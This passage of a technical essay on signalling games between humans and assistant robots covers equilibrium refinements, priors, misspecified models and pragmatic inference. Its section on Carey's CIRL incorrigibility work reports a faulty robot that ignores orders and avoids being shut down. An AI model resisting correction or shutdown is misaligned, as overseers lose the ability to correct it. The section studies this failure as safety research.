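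Stricter refinements don't rule out the pooling equilibrium either. Banks and Sobel (1987) proposed a family of conditions that includes D1. Under D1, the robot must rule out a type if some other type would strictly gain from the unexpected action under every reply that makes the first type willing to take it. After the human makes two paperclips, D1 rules out every type except θ = 0 and θ = 1. The human with θ = 1 gains if the robot makes 90 staples less than 2% of the time, and the human with θ = 0 gains if it does so more than 2.5% of the time. But the robot can still assign probability 5/9 to θ = 0 and 4/9 to θ = 1. The mean of θ is then 4/9, so the pooling equilibrium survives D1.

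A stricter condition in Wolitzky's slides, "never a weak best response", rules out a type if every reply that leaves that type indifferent would make some other type strictly better off. It keeps the same two extremes, because at 2% the human with θ = 1 is indifferent and no type gains, and at 2.5% the same is true of the human with θ = 0.

These refinements have trouble here because the types want opposite things. D1 gives a unique answer in games such as Spence's, where every applicant wants a higher wage. There, the employer can always attribute a signal to the type that finds it easier to send. In the office-supplies game, any reply to two paperclips that deters people who love paperclips is liable to attract people who love staples, so the robot can't easily tell which type had more reason to make two paperclips.

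### Could she explain herself?

Cho and Kreps motivated their criterion by imagining a sender who takes an unexpected action and gives a speech explaining what the receiver should infer from it. Eső and Schummer's *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria* (2009) develops this idea for cases where the usual refinements have little effect.

In one example, an employee is equally likely to have quantitative skills or not, and decides whether to get an MBA. Without an MBA, the employee and the employer each get a payoff of 2. If the employee gets one, the employer can keep the employee in the same job with a raise, which gives each of them 3, or promote the employee to finance or human resources. Quantitative employees love the finance job, and both kinds of employee dislike the human resources job. In one equilibrium, nobody gets an MBA because everyone expects it to lead to human resources.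 This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion and D1, even though both sides would prefer that every employee get an MBA and a raise.

Eső and Schummer argue that an employee who gets an MBA anyway is implicitly claiming to be quantitative. The claim is credible because, if the employer believes it, a quantitative employee gains and a non-quantitative one doesn't. A claim to be non-quantitative would put the employee in human resources, which neither type wants. Only quantitative employees could credibly identify themselves by getting an MBA, so the employer knows how to interpret it and the equilibrium no longer holds.

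The same test gives a different answer in the office-supplies game. Suppose everyone is making one of each and one human makes two paperclips instead. She could mean "I want paperclips", and if the robot believes that, exactly the humans with θ above 51/92 gain. She could also mean "I want staples", as in the inverted code, and if the robot believes that, exactly those with θ below 39/88 gain. Both claims are credible in Eső and Schummer's sense, but their test removes an equilibrium only when there is exactly one such group, so the pooling equilibrium survives. Two earlier concepts that they discuss, one by Grossman and Perry and one by Farrell, would remove it because they require only at least one credible claim.

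I think most people would find this ambiguity silly.

Someone who likes paperclips would make two if she were alone, so making two has an obvious meaning. The formal test doesn't account for this meaning, because it depends only on who would gain if the robot believed each claim.

### Comparing whole equilibria

The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised a more basic objection to the intuitive criterion. The criterion changes what the receiver believes after an unexpected action but leaves the receiver's other beliefs unchanged, so the two sets of beliefs may be inconsistent.

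Suppose that only 1% of applicants in Spence's job market are less productive. If nobody studies, the employer pays everyone 1.99. A more productive applicant could then get 0.015 units of education at a cost of 0.0075. The same education would cost a less productive applicant 0.015, so he would be worse off than before even at a wage of 2. By the intuitive criterion, the employer should conclude that anyone with 0.015 units is more productive and pay them 2, which rules out the pooling equilibrium where nobody studies.

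But if the more productive applicants all do this, anyone without education must be less productive, and the employer should pay them 1 instead of 1.99. The less productive applicants would then study too, and 0.015 units of education would no longer show that an applicant is more productive. The criterion selects an equilibrium in which more productive applicants net 1.5 and less productive ones get 1. A 1% chance that an applicant is less productive is therefore enough to make everyone worse off than under pooling.

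Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite responded in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993) with a refinement that compares whole equilibria and keeps the undefeated ones. Roughly, equilibrium A defeats equilibrium B if some action is used in A but not in B, the types who take that action in A all prefer A to B, and the receiver's belief about the action in B doesn't reflect that these are the types who would take it.

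The natural code defeats pooling on one of each. Under the natural code, the humans who make two paperclips are those with θ above 51/92, and all of them get more than the 51 they would get from pooling. The inverted code also defeats pooling, but nothing defeats the inverted code, because it uses every action.

Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, proposes a test that also applies to actions already in use. The receiver judges that an action makes more sense as part of a different equilibrium if every type who takes it there prefers that equilibrium. If only some do, Zeng checks whether the others would follow once those types had switched. Everyone who makes two paperclips under the natural code is better off than under the inverted one, and no type prefers the inverted code, so the test favours the natural code. Zeng notes that the test can also select among cheap-talk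 equilibria, which the standard refinements can't do, but that it sometimes cycles between equilibria without settling on one.

There is a little evidence about which of these tests people follow. Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, ran an experiment on decisions involving a firm and a less-informed investor. The undefeated equilibrium predicted choices better than the intuitive criterion, which predicted them poorly. This is only a hint about how a person would act with a machine that shares her goals, because that setting is quite different.

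Another approach is to change the game slightly so that the robot has no off-path beliefs to choose. Wolitzky lists several ways to do this, and two of them rule out pooling on one of each. If humans occasionally make the wrong items by accident, whatever their θ, the robot will sometimes see two paperclips and learn nothing from them. It will then make 50 of each, so everyone with θ above 0.5 will prefer to make two paperclips. Alternatively, suppose that looking at what the human made slightly lowers the robot's payoff. If the robot expects one of each from everyone, it won't look, so it can't carry out its threat.

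### How the players might settle on a good equilibrium

The refinements identify which equilibria are reasonable, but the human and the robot also need to choose the same one. If the human uses the natural code and the robot uses the inverted one, they average 24.80, less than half of what they would get with no communication. In *Convention*, David Lewis described how people can solve such problems by agreeing in advance, following precedent, or picking the option that stands out.

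The natural code stands out in the office-supplies game because it has the highest average payoff and people using it make the items they like. The players also reach it if the robot starts by assuming that the human is an expert and each then responds to the other. If her items were worthless tokens, all six codes would have the same average payoff, so the payoffs would give the players no reason to choose one over another. The items' value means that the human gives up some payoff to signal, but it also helps the players agree on what the signals mean.

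The natural meaning of an action has less influence once another code is established. Suppose that some humans always act as experts and ignore the robot. Any number of them, however small, breaks pooling on one of each. The robot sees two paperclips only from people who like paperclips, so it makes 90 more, and everyone else with θ above 51/92 does better by joining them. But the inverted code survives until experts make up about 39% of all humans. Below that, among the people who make two staples, those who want paperclips either outnumber the rest or want them strongly enough to outweigh the rest, so the robot is right to respond with paperclips.

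Agreeing on strategies in advance is more reliable where it is possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that computing the best pair of strategies centrally assumes that someone can program both players, which clearly cannot be done when one is a person. They suggest that the computed strategy could still help train people to be better teachers. For example, a manufacturer could tell owners that making one of each will get them 50 of each. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also find that players who share a code from the start have better guarantees when they learn to play together over many rounds.

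It matters whether the human and the robot agree on a code before or after she learns what she wants. They always have the same interests, but different types of human may prefer different codes. In the breakfast game, before the human knows what she wants, both players prefer the code in which a full kettle means coffee, because she is more likely to want coffee. Once she knows that she wants tea, she prefers the code in which a full kettle means tea and coffee drinkers grind beans, because it gives her 12 instead of 11. But if she can discuss codes with the robot at that point, she can ask for tea directly.

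## How does the prior over the human's values change the outcome?

So far, the robot in the office-supplies game has started knowing nothing about θ, the value of a paperclip to the human. If it had worked for her for a year, its prior would be narrower. If its designers had guessed wrongly about its owners, its prior might exclude her true preferences.

### A robot that already has a rough idea

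If the payoffs stay the same and θ is uniform between 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w, the original game is the case w = 0.5. If w = 0.1, the robot knows from the start that θ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so a robot that ignores the human makes 50 of each.

Let x, the distance between θ and 0.5, be uniform between 0 and w. If the robot ignores the human, she makes two of the item she prefers, together worth 1 + 2x, and the pair's average reward is 51 + w.

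Under the natural code, the human makes one of each if x is below 5/92, for a total of 51. Otherwise she makes two of her favourite, for a total of 46 + 92x. The average is

46 + 46w + 25/(184w),

as long as w is above 5/92.

| w | Range of θ | Robot ignores her | Expert human, literal robot | Natural code | Robot knows θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 51.50 | 69.00 | 69.27 | 69.28 |
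| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 51.30 | 59.80 | 60.25 | 60.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 51.20 | 55.20 | 55.88 | 55.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 51.10 | 51.10 | 51.96 | 51.99 |
| 0.06 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 51.06 | 51.06 | 51.02 | 51.07 |

Signalling is worth 17.77 with the original prior and only 0.86 when w = 0.1. Even if the robot knew θ exactly, the pair would gain only 45(w − 1/18)²/w over what they get when the robot ignores the human. This gain falls to zero at w = 1/18, because 50 of each is then the best choice for every possible θ.

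Deliberate teaching matters more as the prior narrows, though. It accounts for only 0.27 of the 17.77 gain with the original prior, but 0.68 of the 4.68 gain at w = 0.2. At w = 0.1 it accounts for the whole gain, because her ordinary work no longer affects the robot.

### Where best responses get stuck

A literal robot assumes that the human is an expert, so if she makes two paperclips, it infers that θ is between 0.5 and 0.5 + w. The mean of θ is then 0.5 + w/2, and the robot prefers making 90 paperclips to making 50 of each only if this mean is above 5/9. So if w is below 1/9, it makes 50 of each whatever she does.

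The human can't influence such a robot, so her best response is to keep working as an expert. The robot's assumption about her is then correct, and neither player has a reason to change. Alternating best responses therefore stop at once, at an equilibrium in which the robot ignores her, whereas with the original prior they led to the best equilibrium.

At w = 0.1, this equilibrium averages 51.10, while the natural code, which is also an equilibrium, averages 51.96. The two differ in who makes two paperclips. When experts make two, the robot's mean for θ is 0.55, so 90 paperclips are worth 49.5 to it. Under the natural code, anyone with θ below 51/92 makes one of each instead, which raises the mean among those who make two paperclips to 0.577 and the value of 90 paperclips to 51.9. The robot would make 90 of a person's favourite if people with weak preferences stopped making two of theirs,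 but they have no reason to stop until the robot does so. The pair's loss from this is largest just below w = 1/9, at about 1.2.

A little randomness can help the human and robot leave an outcome in which they would otherwise be stuck. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the human respond to an imagined robot that usually picks the best reply but sometimes picks a slightly worse one, so that small changes in the robot's beliefs change its behaviour a little. With strict best replies, such changes may not affect its behaviour at all.

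This works in the office-supplies game at w = 0.1. Suppose the imagined robot chooses each reply with probability proportional to e raised to its expected payoff. After seeing two paperclips, it makes 90 more about 38% of the time, so a human with θ below about 0.551 prefers to make one of each. A robot that expects this infers a mean θ of about 0.575 from two paperclips, and so makes 90 more every time. The human's best response to that robot is the natural code.

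Once w falls below about 0.064, the natural code does worse than having the robot ignore the human, because too many people give up some of their own output to ask for 50 of each, which the robot would have made anyway. In another equilibrium, the robot makes 50 of each after the human makes two of either item, and 90 paperclips after the human makes one of each. Only people with θ above 49/88 make one of each, and everyone else makes two of whichever item they prefer. This equilibrium still beats being ignored until w falls to 5/88 (about 0.057), when nobody wants to make one of each. The gain is tiny (0.004 at w = 0.06), and people who prefer staples don't benefit.

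### A prior that leans towards paperclips

Suppose that θ is uniform between 0.5 and 1, so the robot knows that the human likes paperclips at least as much as staples. This prior is as wide as the one from 0.25 to 0.75, but a signal adds much less. Under the prior from 0.25 to 0.75, the natural code adds 6.79 to what the pair gets when the robot ignores the human. Under the new prior it adds only 0.27, because a robot that ignores her makes 90 paperclips, which is already the right choice for almost 89% of the possible values of θ. The value of a signal depends on how often it would change the robot's choice, which the width of the prior predicts poorly.

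An expert with this prior makes two paperclips, except when θ is exactly 0.5. The outcome therefore depends on what the robot believes if it unexpectedly sees one of each. In the original game, both of the obvious interpretations led it to make 50 of each. Now they lead to different replies:

- If the robot takes one of each to mean that θ is close to 0.5, it makes 50 of each. People with θ below 51/92 then make one of each, and the average is 69.27.
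- If the robot dismisses it as a slip, it keeps its prior mean of 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. Making one of each then costs the human something and gains her nothing, so everyone makes two paperclips and the average is 69.00.

Both are equilibria, but the intuitive criterion rejects the one where everyone makes two paperclips, which averages 69.00. In that equilibrium, the only people who could gain by making one paperclip and one staple instead are those with θ below 51/92. A robot that knows this should respond by making 50 of each, and those people then do gain. The criterion did badly in the original game but works well here because the prior no longer includes people who love staples, who might have made the same move for the opposite reason.

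An engineer would more likely settle the question with a model of human error. A common one gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Under this model, someone with θ near 0.5 is more likely to make one of each than someone with θ near 1, because she loses less payoff by doing so. But if people make many mistakes, the action is weak evidence about θ. The robot's mean estimate of θ falls below 5/9 only if β is above about 11.6. At that level, a person with θ = 0.6 makes two paperclips about ten times as often as one of each. So a designer who assumes people are careless will build a robot that ignores the request, even when the person making it is careful.

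### When the prior leaves out her true preferences

The priors so far have all included the true θ. Suppose instead that the robot's prior runs from 0.5 to 1, but the human has θ = 0.2. She would get 72 from 90 staples and 18 from 90 paperclips.

Suppose the human makes two staples, but the robot's prior gives her true θ zero probability. By Bayes' rule, that probability stays at zero whatever she does. If the robot allows for mistakes, it will favour the θ in its range that makes two staples most likely, which is 0.5. Making more staples will only make the robot more certain that θ is 0.5. It will make 50 of each item, which are worth 50 to her, instead of the 90 staples she wants.

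A tiny prior probability differs from zero because evidence can raise it. How much evidence the robot needs depends on how reliable it thinks the human is. Suppose the robot thinks that θ is either 0.8 (she prefers paperclips) or 0.2 (she prefers staples), with a probability of only 1 in 1,000 for 0.2. It expects her to make two staples 90% of the time if she prefers staples and 10% of the time if she prefers paperclips. Each pair of staples then multiplies the odds on 0.2 by nine. After one pair, the probability is still below 1%, and the robot makes 90 staples only after four pairs. In a game with one move each, a human who prefers staples and makes a pair of them therefore still gets paperclips. If the robot thought that she never made mistakes, one pair would be enough.

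### Carey's faulty robots

Hadfield-Menell and others had shown that a robot that is uncertain about θ can have a reason to defer to a human, because her instructions give it information about θ. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), Carey (2017) asks whether this still holds when a programmer's mistake has left an error in the robot's model of human values.

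In Carey's game, the human only gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

The faulty robot expects a payoff of either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. It treats her order as evidence about θ, but no belief about θ would make the safe action look better. With probability 5%, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. Even with the best possible outcome in every other case, her average payoff is −1.05.

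Carey then adds a shutdown option, worth 0, after the robot has chosen the risky action but before the damage happens. This doesn't help, because the faulty robot still prefers 2 or 54 to 0. Next, Carey forces the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second, which gets her 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

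The human's override stops working if the robot can avoid situations where she could use it. Carey considers two ways of adjusting the robot's rewards to prevent this. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut themselves down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have expected from carrying on works if avoiding the shutdown button lowers the robot's total reward, but fails if avoiding it raises that total even slightly. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being correct.

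The example proves that such failures can happen, but it doesn't show how common they are, since Carey chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50. The argument doesn't depend on those numbers, though, because a human who can only change the robot's beliefs about θ cannot fix an error elsewhere.

Carey says a trivial change to the game would show that a wrong prior causes the same problem. For example, if the robot has the correct reward function but a prior that rules out θ = 1, it expects a reward of 2 from the risky action and takes it regardless of the human's orders.

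If the prior gives θ = 1 even a small probability, the result can be very different. Suppose the robot thinks the human gives the wrong order once in 200 times. An order to take the safe action then multiplies the odds on θ = 1 by 199. The robot obeys once its probability for θ = 1 exceeds 1/52, because the possible loss is so large. In this version of the game, a designer could therefore prevent the disaster by giving θ = 1 a prior probability of 1 in 10,000.

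### Learning the wrong lesson from a push

Physical robots have a similar problem when people care about something that the robot's model doesn't include. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup past a person. She pushes the arm to keep it further from her body, but the robot's model includes only distance from the table, not distance from people. Her push also moves the arm a little closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants the cup lower and carries it lower from then on.

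The robot in this example assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct and treats her push as evidence about which one. Keeping a probability distribution over the hypotheses instead of a single best guess doesn't solve this. According to *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), methods that do so still assume that the robot's space of objectives includes what the human wants.

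Bobu and her co-authors propose that the robot check whether the push makes sense. If she had wanted the cup closer to the table, she could have pushed straight down with less effort. The robot works out the gentlest push u* that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about, compares it with her actual push u, and computes

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. If she used hardly any more effort than necessary, β̂ is high and the robot learns from the correction as usual. If she used much more, β̂ is low, and the robot concludes that she was probably correcting something it doesn't know about, so it changes its estimate very little.

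To test this, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. Afterwards they calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about only some of these features. It was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to correct a feature the robot didn't know about still changed the features it did know about, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it. A second study, with people correcting a robot while it learned, found that the method reduced this unintended learning.

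The office-supplies robot could run a similar check. If its prior runs from 0.5 to 1, two staples is the worst possible action for every θ above 0.5. A robot that notices this could suspect that its prior is wrong and stop to ask what she wants, instead of settling on θ = 0.5.

### Do broad priors solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to give the robot a prior that rules out very little, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) partly supports it. Robots whose models of human preferences lacked some relevant features obeyed less than they should have. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more, and still did better for their owners than a robot that obeyed blindly. The paper therefore recommends a more complex model if designers want the robot to err towards obedience.

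The office-supplies game gives another reason to prefer a broad prior. Suppose θ is between 0.4 and 0.6. A literal robot that knows this makes 50 of each whatever the human does, and the pair averages 51.10. A literal robot that wrongly thinks θ could be anywhere from 0 to 1 responds to two paperclips by making 90 more. If the human knows that, she can use the natural code, and they average 51.96, which is higher because the robot's response now depends on what she makes.

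Broad priors are also becoming more practical. Earlier research on assistance games mostly used about ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a method for an environment with about 10^400 possible goals.

A broad prior covers only the possibilities that its designer thought to include. A uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1 covers every trade-off between paperclips and staples, but not a dislike of noise. Suppose the human slightly prefers paperclips, but her paperclip machine is very loud, so she makes two staples instead. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them on its own quiet machine. The check that Bobu and colleagues propose wouldn't catch this mistake, because someone who prefers staples would also make two staples.

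Carey gives a similar example in which a robot tests its own model by following orders for a while, and then acts independently only if it could predict those orders accurately. Suppose the human keeps choosing the better of two actions, but the robot can't tell the two apart and always performs the worse one. It predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test and then performs the worse action indefinitely.

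Adding features helps, but no designer can add them all. Carey points out that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, so engineers will have to use approximations, which may also contain errors. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation shows that in one order-following problem, a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely, even as it gets more data.

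Broadening the prior is good protection against overconfidence about what the model includes. For things the model leaves out, a robot needs other protection, such as a check for actions that don't make sense or an override that doesn't depend on the model.

### The human has to know the robot's prior

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that both players know the same prior. This is standard in game theory, but it combines two assumptions that can fail separately.

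The analysis assumes that the robot's prior matches how often each θ occurs. If it doesn't, the robot may choose replies that are bad on average. The analysis also assumes that the human knows the robot's prior. She doesn't need a prior of her own when she acts, because she already knows θ, but she does need to predict how the robot will respond, which depends on its prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac state that because both players know the prior, either can calculate the robot's belief after any sequence of actions, given the human's strategy.

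The game with θ between 0.4 and 0.6 shows what happens when the human is wrong about the robot's prior. The robot is literal in every case, and the human does what is best given the prior she thinks the robot has.

| Robot's prior | She thinks the prior is 0.4 to 0.6 | She thinks the prior is 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 51.10 | 51.07 |
| 0 to 1 | 50.60 | 51.96 |

The benefit of a broad prior depends on the owner knowing that the robot has one. If she expects the robot to respond to her choice and it doesn't, she loses very little by having made one of each item when she had a favourite. She loses more if she expects it to ignore her choice and it responds. She makes two paperclips because she likes them slightly more, and the robot makes 90 more when she would have preferred 50 of each. This is the worst result in the table, and the same robot also produces the best one.

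A small difference in priors can also lead the players to choose different codes. In the breakfast game, the code with the higher average payoff is the one in which a full kettle means the more likely drink. Suppose the robot puts the probability of coffee at 0.51 and the human puts it at 0.49, with tea the only alternative. If each picks the code that looks better, a human who wants tea fills the kettle, the robot brews coffee, and she loses 10 out of a possible payoff of 12.

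There is less research on mismatched beliefs like these than on missing features. The closest work is *Expectation Alignment* (2024), which deals with people who are mistaken about a robot's abilities or constraints, rather than its prior. Such a person chooses a reward function that would produce the behaviour she expects from the robot she imagines, but the real robot may do something else. *Expectation Alignment* proves that in some cases no single reward function would make the real robot meet her expectations. It proposes that the robot look for behaviour that meets them and recognise when there isn't any.

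Another option is to do without a prior. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define a repeated game in which the human's preference can change from round to round, without assigning a probability to each preference. They measure the pair's success by regret over the whole sequence of rounds instead of by average payoff under a prior. The players therefore don't need to agree on a prior, but they still have to find a common code while they play.

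## Should the robot read the move as ordinary work or as a message?

To apply Bayes' rule, a robot needs a prior over what the human might want and an assumption about how she chooses her actions. If she warms a teapot, she may just be making breakfast, or she may be telling the robot that she wants tea.

A literal robot assumes that she is getting on with breakfast. A *pragmatic* robot assumes that she chose her action partly for what the robot would learn from it. A human who chooses this way is *pedagogic*. The word "pragmatic" comes from linguistics. If someone says "some of the biscuits are left", the sentence is literally true even if nobody has eaten any, but a listener will conclude that a few have gone, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

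### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac number the players from 0 to 3, following a scheme from behavioural game theory. Each player after player 0 reasons about the one before.

Level 0 is a human who acts as if she were alone, apart from occasional mistakes. Her choices follow the same model of human error as before:

q₀(h | θ) ∝ exp(β Q₀(h; θ)).

Here Q₀ is the value of action h to her without a robot, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. She makes fewer mistakes when her rationality β is higher, because each extra point of payoff makes an action e^β times as likely.

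Level 1 is the literal robot. It assumes that the human is at level 0, so its belief after seeing h is

p₁(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) q₀(h | θ),

and it makes the best reply to that belief, r₁(h).

Level 2 is the pedagogic human. She predicts the literal robot's reply and counts it as part of what her action is worth:

Q₂(h; θ) = u(h, r₁(h); θ), and q₂(h | θ) ∝ exp(β Q₂(h; θ)).

Level 3 is the pragmatic robot. It uses Bayes' rule in the same way as the literal robot, but with the pedagogic human's probabilities:

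p₃(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) q₂(h | θ).

The breakfast game shows how much this can change the robot's beliefs. With the original payoffs, a prior of 0.3 for tea and β = 1, the levels come out like this:

| | Full kettle | Warm teapot | Ground beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0, wants tea | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Level 0, wants coffee | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| Literal robot's probability for tea | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
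| Level 2, wants tea | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Level 2, wants coffee | 73% | under 0.1% | 27% |
| Pragmatic robot's probability for tea | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |

A human who never made mistakes would always fill the kettle if she were alone, so a warm teapot would have probability zero and the robot could draw any conclusion from one. Noise constrains the robot's belief because level-0 humans sometimes warm the teapot by mistake, and tea drinkers do so 2.7 times as often as coffee drinkers. That difference is just enough to persuade the literal robot to brew tea. A tea drinker who knows this warms the teapot on purpose, so the pragmatic robot is almost certain that a human who warms it is a tea drinker.

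This works only if the robot thinks she is careful enough. If β is below about 0.85, the literal robot brews coffee whatever she does. A tea drinker then has no reason to warm the teapot, and the higher levels don't help her.

### A robot that expects to be taught

There is no obvious reason to stop at level 3. The human could anticipate the pragmatic robot, another robot could anticipate that human, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this regress by computing the best pair of strategies for players who can coordinate perfectly beforehand. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, wanted a solution that didn't require such coordination, because people are not perfectly rational and can't always agree on a plan with a robot in advance.

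They looked for a point at which another level would change nothing. In their model, the human's choices follow

π(h | s, b, r; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, h, r; θ)),

where s is the state of the task, b is the robot's current belief and r is the robot's action, which the human sees before she chooses her own. Q is the total payoff that the pair can expect from then on. The robot updates its belief with b′(θ) ∝ π(h | s, b, r; θ) b(θ). The two formulas depend on each other, because what an action is worth depends on what the robot will conclude from it, and the robot's conclusion depends on what each action is worth. Fisac and his co-authors start from the end of the task and work backwards, finding values at each step that satisfy both formulas.

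The idea comes from a model of human teaching by the cognitive scientists Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths. In that model, the teacher wants the learner to believe the truth. In the robot version, the human wants to finish a task, so she teaches the robot only as far as that helps her finish.

Fisac and colleagues tested the model in a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, but no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Either player can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, and the pair scores only if they make the dish the human had in mind.

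In one scenario, the human wants soup and the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On the second turn she waits. A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach then, so a pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup, and they make it. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails, because it assumes that she behaves as if it already knew the recipe and so learns too little from her waiting.

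They also calculated how often the pair would succeed with four possible recipes, if the robot began by thinking them equally likely:

| Human's rationality | Expert human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does about as well with a fairly error-prone human (β = 2.5) as the literal robot does with a perfect one. The simulated human chose her actions by the same formula the robot used to interpret them, so these figures show how much pragmatic interpretation can gain when the robot's model of the human is exactly right. The human and the robot also change together in the table, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

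The model also does not guarantee a unique solution. If the human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, swapping the colours satisfies the formulas as well as matching them does, much like the inverted code in the office-supplies game. Fisac and his co-authors leave it to later work to explain how a person and a robot would settle on the natural pairing.

### The ceiling in the block game

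Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game is simple enough to follow through every level. In it, a literal robot can build the wrong shape whatever the human does. The game starts with two stacked blocks. The human adds a block, and then the robot adds the last one. One possible goal, the low shape, needs both new blocks at the side. The other, a tall L, needs one at the side and one on top. The pair gains 1 for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

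| Human's block | Robot's block | Payoff if she wants the low shape | Payoff if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the robot's prior probability for the low shape. After the human places a block at the side, the inference ceiling limits the literal robot's posterior for that shape to 2b / (1 + b), which is below 1/2 when b is below 1/3. In that case, the robot always does the opposite of what the human did, and the tall shape results whichever move the human made.

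The ceiling is more general than this example. Suppose that k moves are equally good for her true goal, that m moves are equally good for the only other goal, and that all k are among the m. After seeing one of the k, the literal robot's posterior for her true goal is at most

m b / (m b + k (1 − b)).

This exceeds 1/2 only when b is above k / (k + m). If the two goals have exactly the same best moves, the posterior equals the prior. This happens with the first block, because both shapes need one and she doesn't care where it goes. With more than two goals, the robot drops those for which the observed move isn't best, divides each remaining goal's prior by the number of moves that are best for it, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, had already proved that such a ceiling exists however rational the human is.

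The threshold depends on how the designer counts moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat a block on any of the tower's four sides as the same move, because the human doesn't care which way the shape faces. If the robot counted them separately, the low shape would have four best moves and the tall shape five. The threshold would then rise from 1/3 to 4/9, making the robot harder to persuade even with the same blocks and the same human.

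### One more round of reasoning

Take a prior of 0.25 for the low shape, with which a block at the side raises the literal robot's probability only to 0.4.

The level-2 human now works out how the robot will respond to each move. As in the office-supplies game with a narrow prior, the literal robot she imagines sometimes makes mistakes. It follows the same kind of formula as the level-0 human, with its own rationality β_R. With β_R = 1, the imagined robot puts its block at the side about 40% of the time after she has used the side, and about 88% of the time after she has used the top. Her moves are then worth:

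| She wants | Side | Top |
|---|---|---|
| The low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

At level 0, a human who wants the tall shape was indifferent between placing a block on top and placing it at the side, but now she prefers the top by 0.56. After a block on top, the imagined robot is certain of her goal and makes the wrong move only 12% of the time. After a block at the side, it is only 60% sure that she wants the tall shape, so it makes the wrong move 40% of the time.

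If she is rational enough to act on this preference every time, a block at the side can only come from someone who wants the low shape. The pragmatic robot's posterior for the low shape is then 1, compared with 0.4 for the literal robot. The pair gets 2 whichever shape she wants, compared with an average of 1.5 with a literal robot. This is the same inference as with the biscuits. "Some" fits both situations, but the speaker would have said "all" in the one where it fits, so a listener who hears "some" can infer the other.

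*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) describes this pattern for a teacher and a learner. One signal fits two hypotheses and another fits only the second. A cooperative teacher uses the unambiguous signal for the second hypothesis, so the learner can safely take the ambiguous one to mean the first hypothesis.

### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in every game that meets two conditions. Both conditions apply at a particular point in the game, when the robot holds a particular belief.

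- *The signals are disjoint.* For every goal, the moves that are best for the level-2 human are not best for any other goal.
- *The signals are free.* After any of these moves, the pair can still earn the oracle value.

Written out, the second condition is

max over r of Q^O(s, h, r; θ) = V^O(s; θ) for every signal h that stands for θ,

where Q^O is the total payoff from the actions h and r if both players know θ from then on, and the oracle value V^O is the highest such total from state s. The block game meets this condition because the right reply turns either signal into a payoff of 2, the most that anyone could get.

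A game that satisfies both conditions is action-separable at that point. The theorem is that the level-2 human and the level-3 robot then form an optimal equilibrium of the whole remaining game, in the limit where both are perfectly rational. The proof takes four steps:

1. Since the signals are disjoint, the robot's posterior for her true goal goes to 1 after a single move.
2. Since the signals are free, the robot's best reply gives the pair the oracle value. They also get it in later turns, because no uncertainty remains.
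3. No pair of strategies can beat the oracle value for any goal, so this pair is optimal.
4. The players share a payoff, so neither can gain by departing from an optimal pair.

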